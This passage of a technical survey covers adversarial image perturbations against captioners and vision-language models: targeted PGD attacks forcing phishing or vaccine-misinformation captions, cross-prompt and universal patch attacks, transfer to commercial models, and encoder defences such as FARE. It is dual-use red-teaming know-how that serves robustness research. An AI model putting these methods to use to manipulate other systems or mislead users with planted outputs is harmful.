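The victim model's preprocessing may also weaken transfer. Suppose a captioner halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. Changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 within a block cancel out, while four changes of +8 survive in full. Optimising an attack at one resolution does not favour the second pattern. The success of input diversity on classifiers suggests that the effect is substantial, but Wu and colleagues, who used the method on a captioner, did not test different preprocessing separately.

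Large perturbations can survive unknown preprocessing, at least when the victim is a classifier. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* also submitted its images to Clarifai, a commercial service with an undisclosed model, training set and list of labels. Targeted perturbations computed on VGG-16 alone made the service return labels unrelated to the original image in 57% of cases, but labels close to the target in only 2%. Using four source models raised these rates to 76% and 18%.

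## 2023–2026: White-box PGD against captioners built on large pretrained models

In 2023, researchers began running PGD on captioners that combine a pretrained vision transformer with a language model of several billion parameters. Size and extensive pretraining gave these models little protection. Changing each pixel value by a single brightness step was often enough for an attack to succeed, and an attacker could make the models output text that was not a caption at all, such as a web address. Researchers also used PGD for defence, by training the vision encoder on images perturbed with it.

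### The gradient through encoder, connector and language model

LLaVA, an open-weight model used in many of these tests, connects CLIP's vision transformer to the language model Vicuna through a projector. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder but adds cross-attention layers to its language model, MPT-7B, in which each word position draws on the image features most relevant to it.

The caption loss is the same as for Show-and-Tell, except that each word's probability now also depends on the prompt. For LLaVA, write J for the rates at which the encoder's features change with the pixels, C for the rates at which the projected tokens change with those features, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected tokens. The chain rule gives

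∇ₓL = Jᵀ Cᵀ g

Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left, going through the language model, then the projector, then the encoder. In OpenFlamingo, the gradient leaves the language model at every cross-attention layer, and these contributions add up before they reach the encoder.

The developers of both models kept the encoder frozen, as Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust CLIP*. Freezing keeps the encoder's weights unchanged during training, but the gradient still passes through them to the pixels.

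Unlike Show-and-Tell's decoder, these language models can attend to the image at every word. This gives the gradient for a late word a direct route back to the pixels, which probably helps the attacker. The attacker can also choose from many more target captions. Chen and colleagues used only sentences that Show-and-Tell was known to produce, but a language model trained on web text can write almost any sentence.

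The main disadvantage for the attacker is the amount of memory required. OpenFlamingo has 9 billion parameters, which take up 18 GB at two bytes each, and backpropagation needs additional memory to store intermediate results.

### One brightness step on OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a manipulated image that other people then ask a model about. The perturbation has to escape notice, so they used small L∞ budgets of 1/255 and 4/255.

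Their attack was APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with large steps and checks the loss at intervals. If the loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. It also carries some momentum from one step to the next.

The earlier one-pixel example shows how this works. A change of δ raises the loss by 6δ − δ², and the budget is 8. If we ignore momentum, steps of 8 alternate between δ = 0 and δ = 8. Steps of 4 then reach δ = 4, steps of 2 bring no improvement, and a step of 1 reaches the maximum at δ = 3. Plain PGD would need the right step size from the start.

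On 100 COCO images with a budget of 1/255, the number of steps made a large difference. CIDEr scores here and below are multiplied by 100.

| APGD steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

A single step, which is close to FGSM, did little damage. Ten steps spoiled many captions, but a targeted attack needed hundreds. Testing with only ten steps would therefore have made OpenFlamingo appear safe from targeted attacks at this budget.

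The main tests used 500 steps on 1,000 images, the most that Schlarmann and Hein had the resources to run. Without an attack, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on COCO was 84.0. The untargeted attack lowered it to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. For comparison, human captions randomly assigned to the wrong images scored 3.0.

A targeted attack counted as successful if the output contained the exact target text. OpenFlamingo can take captioned example images before the image it has to describe, so Schlarmann and Hein tested whether perturbing the examples helped the attack.

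| Target | Budget | No examples | Four examples, unperturbed | Four examples, also perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

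The longer sentence was much harder to force at the smaller perturbation budget. Unperturbed examples did not protect the model, and perturbing the examples gave the attacker more pixels to change.

Even the smaller budget allows somewhat larger perturbations than Show-and-Fool's. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by one brightness step (1/255) gives an L2 norm of 3.0 on the −1 to 1 scale. Show-and-Fool's exact-caption attack needed an average of 2.2, on larger images. At 4/255, the norm can reach 12.2.

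Xu and colleagues had suggested that such attacks break the captioner's grammar. In the published untargeted examples, the captions at 1/255 were fluent but wrong. The caption for a herd of horses became "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." At 4/255, some were still fluent, but one repeated the words "spider web" over and over. These few examples fit the idea that sentences break when an attack perturbs an image far more than is needed to make its caption wrong.

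### Attacking without knowing the prompt

An image that makes a model output a false caption in reply to one prompt may fail when the user words the request differently. Optimising over several prompts helps. The Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further by making the prompts resist the attack:

min over δᵥ of max over δₜ of L(x + δᵥ, t + δₜ, target)

Here δᵥ is the perturbation to the image x, and δₜ is a perturbation to the numerical representation of the prompt t. PGD steps on the image make the target text more likely. Occasional steps on the prompt make it less likely, so the image perturbation has to work under increasingly unfavorable prompts. The attacker then discards δₜ and publishes only the perturbed image.

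In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) confirmed that CroPA works across more prompts than simpler attacks do, but found it especially weak on captioning and classification. It is also slow, taking more than six hours to perturb 50 images on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

### CaptionFool: the same patches on every image

PGD normally computes a new perturbation for each image. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) looked for a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern of pixel changes that makes the captioner mention a chosen word when added to any image. The attack targeted BLIP, whose vision transformer divides a 384 × 384 image into 576 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Parekh reports 577 patches, which matches the transformer's token count if you count the extra token that summarises the image.

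The attack changes only three, five or seven patches. To choose them, Parekh ran BLIP on a small batch of photographs from Flickr, averaged its attention weights, and listed the patches that received the most attention in each photograph. The patches that appeared on these lists most often became the fixed positions for the attack.

Parekh then optimised the pixels in those patches over the whole batch, using 150 steps of Adam rather than PGD's sign steps. The main loss is the caption loss on "a picture of a" followed by the chosen word. A second, lightly weighted loss acts on the attention in the encoder's first six layers. The table gives average success rates on 50 COCO images not used in the optimisation.

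| Chosen words | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| Offensive words | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| Offensive slang | 46% | 78% | 95% |

Parekh describes this as generating arbitrary target captions, but the examples suggest that a caption only had to contain the target word. For the target word "bottle", one output was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", where BLIP chose everything except the target. Some ordinary objects might have appeared in a caption without the attack, and Parekh doesn't report how often they did for unperturbed images. This is hardly a concern for "embonpoint", an old word for plumpness, which the seven-patch attack produced 94% of the time.

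Seven patches cover only 1.2% of the image, but the perturbation can still be visible. Patch-Fool, the method Parekh adapted, doesn't limit how much each pixel can change and leaves visibly noisy squares. Parekh limits the pixel changes but doesn't specify the limit. A version that scattered the changes over the image needed to alter 20–35% of the pixels, so concentrating them in patches that receive a lot of attention evidently helps.

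Parekh tested CaptionFool only on BLIP and left newer models such as BLIP-2 and GPT-4V for future work. The paper's claims of "transferability" refer to new images.

### Training the encoder on PGD images

Mądry and colleagues had used PGD to train classifiers that resist attack. Applying the same min-max training to a whole captioner would take a lot of compute, but many captioners share CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore trained only the encoder and put it back into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without changing anything else.

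Their method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. Write φ for the encoder being trained and φ₀ for the original one. For each image x, training minimises

max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Training uses ten steps of PGD to search for the perturbed image z whose features are furthest from the original encoder's features for x, then adjusts φ to bring them closer. If this distance becomes small, the language model receives nearly the same input as it did from the original encoder, with or without an attack, so it needs no retraining. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

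An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet images with the names of their classes. This can distort features that matter for other content. The training loss also depends only on the direction of the feature vector, but a captioner's language model uses the vector's length as well.

The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO. The attacks are white-box attacks on the complete captioner with the encoder named in each row.

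| Encoder, training budget | LLaVA, no attack | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, no attack | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 79.7 | 1.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 66.9 | 21.6 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 79.1 | 19.5 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 74.1 | 22.8 |

With the stronger version of FARE, LLaVA lost 13 points on unperturbed images, about 11% of its score. Its score under a 4/255 attack rose from 3.1 to 40.9, which is still less than half of its score without an attack.

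FARE protected much better against targeted attacks than against attacks that only try to make the caption worse. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 APGD steps. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the target text every time, even at the smaller budget of 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA never produced it at either budget.

Two methods from July 2026 change the training loss. DAFT, from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds captions to FARE's objective. It requires a perturbed image to be closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch, by a margin of 0.2 in cosine similarity. CARE, from *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), trains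 one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's. It keeps the two encoders' outputs on unperturbed images similar and averages their weights into a single encoder.

| LLaVA's encoder, trained at 4/255 | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, in the DAFT test | 107.8 | 56.9 | 45.2 |
| DAFT | 105.3 | 59.9 | 48.1 |
| FARE, in the CARE test | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| CARE | 103.6 | 59.2 | 40.5 |

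DAFT gained about 3 points under attack and lost 2.5 without one. CARE gained 2 points at the smaller budget and nothing at the larger one. The scores under attack come from samples of 500 to 1,000 images, so differences this small are weak evidence of which method is best.

### Adversarial training from the start

FARE has to keep its features close to those of the original CLIP, which limits how far training can change the encoder. A developer who drops this requirement must train the connector and language model to work with the new encoder, but the gains are much larger.

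In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on perturbed web images. They used PGD to make each image match the wrong captions, and trained the encoder to match it with the right one. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the normal amount of computation, so they began with small images and two PGD steps and ended with full-size images and four. They then trained LLaVA on perturbed images too, and reported that it captioned attacked images about 30% better than models with earlier defences.

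*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) built LLaVA models around existing encoders with similar large-scale training. With the largest encoder, LLaVA scored 76.6 on COCO under an attack of 4/255, compared with 35.1 for FARE. Without an attack, it scored 110.4, below FARE's 117.3 and the original CLIP's 126.5.

Those encoders had a final round of adversarial training on ImageNet labels. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also tested AdvXLCLIP, the versions without this round. The table gives LLaVA's CIDEr scores on COCO. The ensemble attack runs APGD with several reference captions instead of one, then attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision.

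| Encoder | No attack | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 77.3 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXL-G, with final ImageNet round | 108.4 | 95.5 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

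With AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as the original CLIP encoder, the captioner scores only one point lower on unperturbed images. Robustness therefore doesn't have to make captions noticeably worse, provided that someone has paid for the pretraining. Even so, the strongest attack more than halved the score.

The last two columns use the same budget, but FARE's score falls from 48.6 to 17.9 under the stronger attack. A captioner's score under any one attack is an upper limit on its score against the best possible attack. Targeted results also depend on the set-up. *Robust-LLaVA* reports that 12% of targeted attacks at 8/255 succeeded against FARE, while Malik and colleagues found them largely successful against a version of FARE they had retrained on larger images.

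Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images paired with text matters more than scale alone. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the ImageNet-only encoder was also smaller and trained on far less data.

They also found that the rest of the captioner cannot make up for a fragile encoder. When they trained LLaVA on perturbed images with the original CLIP encoder, its average captioning score on unperturbed images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the ensemble attack still reduced it to zero. *Double Visual Defense* describes a similar collapse. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the score under the ensemble attack from 41.6 to 43.5 but lowered the score on unperturbed images by 4 points.

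### White-box access today

Schlarmann and Hein point out that the white-box assumption holds fully for open-weight captioners. Anyone can download LLaVA or OpenFlamingo and compute the gradients these attacks use. Publishing a robust encoder also gives attackers its weights, but the scores above already account for this access.

An attacker who has the weights still doesn't know everything about how someone runs the model. The user may choose a different prompt, which is the problem CroPA addresses, or alter the image first. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before giving them to LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder. This raised LLaVA's captioning scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies. An attacker who adapts further might do better, since researchers have broken many earlier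 defences based on randomness.

If a company keeps its language model private but uses a public encoder, an attacker can compute J in the gradient formula above, but not C or g. They can therefore attack the encoder's features but cannot optimise directly for a chosen sentence. If the company has fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker can only approximate J, with an accuracy that depends on how much the weights have changed.

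An attacker who can access a captioner only through an app or API and doesn't know its encoder cannot compute these gradients, and needs a black-box method such as transferring an attack from another model.

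## 2023–2026: Transfer between pretrained vision-language models

Since 2023, researchers have tested how well attacks transfer between pretrained vision-language models, mostly on image–text retrieval rather than captioning. In retrieval, a model ranks captions by how well they match an image, or ranks images for a caption.

Plain PGD transfers poorly between these models, and attacks designed for transfer do much better. However, most published success rates for the newer attacks come from attacks that change both the image and the captions, whereas a captioner receives only the image.

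### Plain PGD on retrieval models

The supplement to the 2026 paper *Transform to Transfer* compares several attacks on 1,000 Flickr30K photographs with a budget of 8/255. The source model in the table below is ALBEF. TCL, one of the victim models, has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives. The other two victims are versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer and one with a CNN.

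*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SGA, which perturbs the image and changes one word in its caption. *Transform to Transfer* proposes a method that does the same. BERT-Attack changes only the word. Its row in the table comes from *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An attack succeeds if the victim model no longer ranks a correct caption first.

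| Attack | Changes | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Image | 93.74% | 24.30% | 10.67% | 14.05% |
| BERT-Attack | Caption | 11.57% | 12.64% | 29.33% | 32.69% |
| SGA | Both | 99.90% | 87.88% | 36.69% | 39.59% |
| *Transform to Transfer* | Both | 100% | 99.89% | 92.27% | 93.36% |

PGD kept about a quarter of its effect when transferred to TCL and less than a sixth when transferred to either CLIP model. ALBEF, TCL and the first CLIP model all use a vision transformer of the same design and size, so a shared encoder design is not enough for transfer. PGD pushed the correct captions out of TCL's top ten for only 7.6% of the photographs, and out of the first CLIP model's top ten for only 1.2%.

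In the BERT-Attack row, changing a word alone succeeds in only 12.64% of cases on TCL, so the perturbed image must account for most of SGA's 87.88%. On the CLIP transformer, changing a word alone succeeds in 29.33% of cases, and SGA's rate is only 7 points higher. The two effects may not simply add up, but SGA's rates on CLIP are weak evidence of how well its image perturbations transfer. The newest attack's 92.27% is too high for a changed word to explain, unless the attack chooses words far better than BERT-Attack does.

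Even PGD's 10.67% may overstate transfer to CLIP. Lu and colleagues ran the same comparison with a budget of 2/255, and PGD succeeded in 3.06% of cases on TCL and 8.96% on the CLIP transformer. Quadrupling the budget multiplied the rate on TCL by eight but hardly changed the rate on CLIP. One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues shrank images made on ALBEF from 384 to 224 pixels per side before giving them to CLIP, which may have caused some errors by itself. Perturbations from the CLIP CNN, which needed no resizing, succeeded against the CLIP transformer in only 1.10% of cases at the smaller budget. Testing CLIP on resized but unattacked images would show how many errors resizing causes.

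PGD was also weak in these tests against its own source model, ALBEF. At 2/255, PGD fooled ALBEF on 52% of photographs, while SGA did so on 97%. Some of SGA's advantage must therefore come from a better loss.

### What makes the image perturbation transfer

Lu and colleagues traced many failed transfers to photographs having several correct captions. Co-Attack, an earlier method, moves the image away from a single caption, so on another model the perturbed image can end up close to a different correct caption. Of the images with which Co-Attack had fooled ALBEF, 50.5% failed on TCL in this way, compared with 28.9% for SGA.

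SGA uses about five captions per photograph and five resized copies of the image. It first changes a word in each caption, then looks for the perturbed image that minimises

sum over captions i and sizes s of cos(features of the image at size s, features of caption i)

Finally, it changes the caption again to move the caption away from the perturbed image. The resized copies serve the same purpose as input diversity in attacks on classifiers, because the perturbation has to work at several scales.

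Methods taken directly from attacks on classifiers helped less than might be expected. Adding momentum to Co-Attack raised its success rate from 15% to 25% on TCL, but only from 24% to 25% on the CLIP transformer, and lowered it from 77% to 65% on ALBEF itself. Lu and colleagues concluded that attacks on these models must account for the connection between images and captions.

Later results qualify this by showing that extra steps need not hurt transfer when the image varies from step to step, as researchers had also found for classifiers. Li and colleagues combined SGA with a stronger set of image transformations and ran it for 50 steps instead of 10. With the CLIP transformer as the source and a budget of 8/255, the success rate rose from 22% to 54% on ALBEF and from 53% to 89% on the CLIP CNN. With the CLIP CNN as the source, the gains were only about 5 to 7 points. Because they changed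 the transformations and the number of steps together, their test does not show how much each contributed.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the image's contribution separately in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*. Their method, RAO, mixes the gradients from earlier steps in random proportions, keeps the mixtures that improve the attack, and computes further gradients at the points those mixtures lead to. They computed perturbations on the CLIP transformer with a budget of 2/255 and tested them on TCL.

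| Version of RAO | Success rate on TCL |
|---|---|
| Image only, without transformations or mixed gradients | 5.3% |
| Image only, with transformations | 11.6% |
| Image only, with both | 13.9% |
| Caption only | 20.1% |
| Image and caption | 33.8% |

The two techniques more than doubled the effect of the image perturbation, mostly because of the transformations. Still, a reader who saw only the last row would overestimate the effect of the image alone by more than a factor of two.

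### From retrieval to captions

Captioning tests avoid this problem because the victim model never receives the altered caption. In the usual test, the attacker computes image perturbations on ALBEF with a retrieval loss, then gives the perturbed images to BLIP to caption. The table shows results on COCO, with CIDEr and BLEU-4 multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Test | Source | Budget | CIDEr | Fall in CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
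|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | Lu et al. | ALBEF | 2/255 | 133.3 → 125.5 | 6% | 39.7 → 37.4 |
| SGA | Lu et al. | ALBEF | 2/255 | 133.3 → 116.0 | 13% | 39.7 → 34.8 |
| LSSA | November 2025 | ALBEF | 2/255 | 133.3 → 108.7 | 18% | 39.7 → 33.8 |
| RAO | November 2026 | ALBEF | 2/255 | 133.0 → 104.6 | 21% | 39.6 → 30.8 |
| SADCA | November 2026 | ALBEF | 2/255 | 133.0 → 104.3 | 22% | 39.6 → 31.9 |
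| SGA | March 2026 | ALBEF | 8/255 | 133.3 → 91.4 | 31% | 39.7 → 28.0 |
| SADCA | March 2026 | ALBEF | 8/255 | 133.3 → 50.3 | 62% | 39.7 → 17.4 |
| HRA | January 2026 | ALBEF | 12/255 | 131.4 → 108.2 | 18% | 39.3 → 32.7 |
| HRA | January 2026 | CLIP, transformer | 12/255 | 131.4 → 106.6 | 19% | 39.3 → 32.4 |

Liu, Zhou and He (2025) introduced LSSA in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*. It shuffles the pieces of one randomly chosen block of the image before each gradient computation. SADCA, an attack by Li and colleagues, moves the image away from its own captions and towards the captions of other photographs, and keeps changing the words as the image changes. The November 2026 rows are from Shen and colleagues, who tested SADCA alongside RAO.

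At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the fall in CIDEr grew from 13% to about 22% over three years of work. Increasing the budget made a bigger difference. SADCA's effect nearly tripled between 2/255 and 8/255, although the two teams may also have run it with different settings. At 8/255, BLIP lost well over half its CIDEr score to perturbations computed on a different model for a different task.

HRA, from *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026), has a harder task than the other attacks because it computes one universal perturbation from Flickr30K photographs and adds it to every COCO image. Even with the largest budget in the table, it did less damage than SADCA, which adapts to each photograph, did at 2/255.

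None of these captioning tests includes plain PGD or random noise. The 6% fall under Co-Attack, the closest attack to PGD, suggests that PGD would do little at 2/255. In Wu and colleagues' earlier experiment, noise with a typical change of about 10 brightness steps lowered CIDEr by 1.5%, so noise is unlikely to explain the larger falls here.

Zhang and colleagues report that all the universal attacks they tested weakened when moved from retrieval to other tasks. They attribute this to retrieval's dependence on the overall similarity between an image and a text, whereas captioning needs finer detail. That is plausible, but their comparison also changes the dataset, the victim model and the measure of success, and it omits the altered words. In retrieval, omitting those words cut HRA's success rate from 41% to 20% when transferring from CLIP to ALBEF. A 20% success rate can't be compared directly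 with the 19% fall in CIDEr for captioning, but these figures don't clearly show that the image perturbation itself lost strength. Testing one model on both tasks with the same perturbed images would be more informative.

Transfer between two models can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. RAO succeeded in 62% of cases when transferred from ALBEF to the CLIP transformer, but in 32% from CLIP to ALBEF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models capture the features that others have learned, but not the reverse. Part of the gap arises because CLIP is easier to fool regardless of any change to the image. Changing a word fools CLIP in 29% of cases and ALBEF in only 10%.

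The captioning tests only measure transfer to BLIP, so they cannot show this asymmetry, but they do show that the choice of source model matters. Of the six universal attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, all but HRA lowered BLIP's CIDEr score more with ALBEF as the source than with CLIP.

### Matching a target image's features

To make an unseen captioner produce a chosen description, the attacker needs a target for the perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposes features from a public encoder such as CLIP. In one version of the attack, the image's features approach the text features of the target caption. In the other, a text-to-image model first draws a picture of the target caption, and the attacker maximises

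cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) )

where f is the source's image encoder and x_target is the generated picture. Aafaq and colleagues had matched images in a similar way, but with the victim's own encoder. Here the attacker hopes that the victim's encoder will also place the perturbed image near the target picture. Its decoder would then receive features like those of the target scene and could describe that scene in its own words. This is more likely the more the two encoders resemble each other.

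In *Chain of Attack* (2025), Xie, Bie and colleagues use a public captioner to describe the current perturbed image at each step. The attack combines the features of the image and its caption, then moves the combination towards that of the target image-caption pair and away from that of the original pair.

The perturbations were computed on one CLIP model with a budget of 8/255 and tested on five victim models. A language model gave each output 1 point if its main content matched the target, half a point if it fitted neither the target nor the original, and none if it still described the original. The first three columns of results give the average score as a percentage, and the last gives the share of outputs that no longer described the original.

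| Victim | Image–text matching | Image–image matching | Chain of Attack | Chain of Attack, original lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 69.3% | 76.6% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| UniDiffuser | 80.2% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| SmallCap | 22.1% | 47.1% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 3.0% | 2.6% | 14.5% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 2.7% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 24.3% |

LLaVA's scores came almost entirely from half points. The 7B model averaged 14.5%, and 28.4% of its outputs had lost the original content, which implies that only about 0.6% of outputs matched the target. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for the 13B model and about 97% for ViECap. The attack could therefore control what ViECap's captions said almost every time, but on LLaVA it could do little more than cause errors.

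Xie and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. Their two LLaVA models support this only weakly, since nearly doubling the size lowered the score by only 2 points. LLaVA also differs from the smaller captioners in other ways, including its encoder, a larger version of CLIP than the one used as the source. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the similarity between LLaVA's outputs and the target captions by less than one point on a 100-point scale. In this test, the perturbation's direction seems to have limited transfer more than its size did.

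### Why several source encoders help

An attacker can improve the direction by matching the target's features in several encoders at once. With M encoders f₁ to f_M, the attack minimises

D₁(f₁(x + δ), f₁(x_target)) + … + D_M(f_M(x + δ), f_M(x_target))

where each D measures the distance between two sets of features. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives a reason that also applied to classifiers: a perturbation that has to satisfy several encoders depends less on the quirks of any one of them.

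A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose every encoder's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The gradients of any two encoders then have a cosine of 0.10. Averaging the gradients of four source encoders leaves the shared part unchanged but halves the private part to 1.5, which raises the cosine with a fifth encoder's gradient to 0.18. The cosine approaches 0.32 as the number of sources grows, so each additional source helps less than the one before.

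*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a paper about AI agents that are supposed to respect a price limit, reports better transfer when perturbations are computed on more than one model. Perturbations computed on Qwen-VL alone succeeded against GPT-4o in 13% of cases, and those from LLaVA-1.6 alone in 16%. Using both models raised the rate to 41%, but adding two more raised it only to 45%. The paper describes these rounded figures as indicative.

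Averaging does not remove quirks that all the sources share, so an attack that uses only CLIP models as sources may overfit to CLIP. The success rates in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* are consistent with this, at 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses three CLIP models as sources for attacks on 15 victim models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment* also includes encoders trained without text, which should make the quirks the sources share less specific to CLIP. During the attack, it adjusts each encoder's weight according to how similarity to the target is changing under that encoder.

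### Tests on closed commercial models

In their paper at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, Li and colleagues also tested SADCA on commercial models. They computed the perturbations on ALBEF alone, using Flickr30K photographs and a budget of 8/255. They then asked each model whether the picture matched its caption, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The table gives error rates, including those for unaltered images and captions.

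| Model | No attack | SGA | SADCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.9% | 50.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 41.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.0% | 30.1% | 52.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 21.8% | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (open weights) | 14.4% | 47.0% | 86.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (open weights) | 3.5% | 17.6% | 40.3% |

These rates do not show that the models misperceived the images, because the attack also changed a word in each caption, and a changed caption can be false. In an example from *Transform to Transfer*, which alters captions in the same way, "snowmobile riders" in the snow became "bike riders". The correct answer to that caption is "No", but this test would count it as an error.

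The results without an attack also suggest that a model's apparent robustness partly depends on how strictly it reads captions. GPT-5 rejected almost a quarter of the genuine captions, while LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, rejected 3.5%. A model that checks every word will look more vulnerable in this test than one that tends to say "Yes". Li and colleagues could have separated the effect of strictness from that of the attack by showing the models the perturbed images with the original captions, and the original images with the changed ones.

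SADCA's advantage over SGA is somewhat better evidence, since both attacks change one word. GPT-5's error rate was 28 points higher under SADCA than under SGA, but SADCA may simply choose words that make the captions more clearly false.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on four older open models, with ALBEF as the source model and a perturbation budget of 2/255. The models' error rates rose from below 1% to 22% for BLIP-2, 12% for VisualGLM, 28% for MiniGPT-4 and 21% for PandaGPT. The captions had again been altered, and SGA produced error rates within about 2 points of these. Since better image perturbations made little difference, the changed words may account for much of the effect.

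Testing an attack on a commercial captioner would require having the model describe the perturbed image freely and a judge compare the description with the original scene. Li and colleagues did not run such a test, and a yes-or-no answer cannot replace it.

### When the source and victim share an encoder

Plain white-box attacks can transfer well between captioners with the same encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo on COCO images they had perturbed on LLaVA. The two captioners share a CLIP encoder but otherwise differ. OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score fell from about 80 without an attack to 8.3. Images perturbed on OpenFlamingo also transferred to LLaVA.

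Schlarmann and colleagues then replaced OpenFlamingo's encoder with adversarially trained versions and tested it on the same images. OpenFlamingo's scores stayed between 65 and 78. This test comes close to changing only the encoder, and it suggests that a different decoder does little to stop an untargeted attack. However, the replacement encoders were also more resistant to perturbations, so the encoder mismatch alone cannot explain the recovery.

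Fewer recent models offer this shortcut. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), BLIP-2 uses EVA-CLIP, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have a different encoder. Plain PGD still transfers poorly to victims like these, as older work found for white-box attacks. Untargeted attacks designed for transfer no longer have this limitation, at least at 8/255, where SADCA cut BLIP's CIDEr score by 62%. The success of targeted attacks depends on the victim. Attacks using one CLIP source controlled most of ViECap's captions but almost none of LLaVA's.
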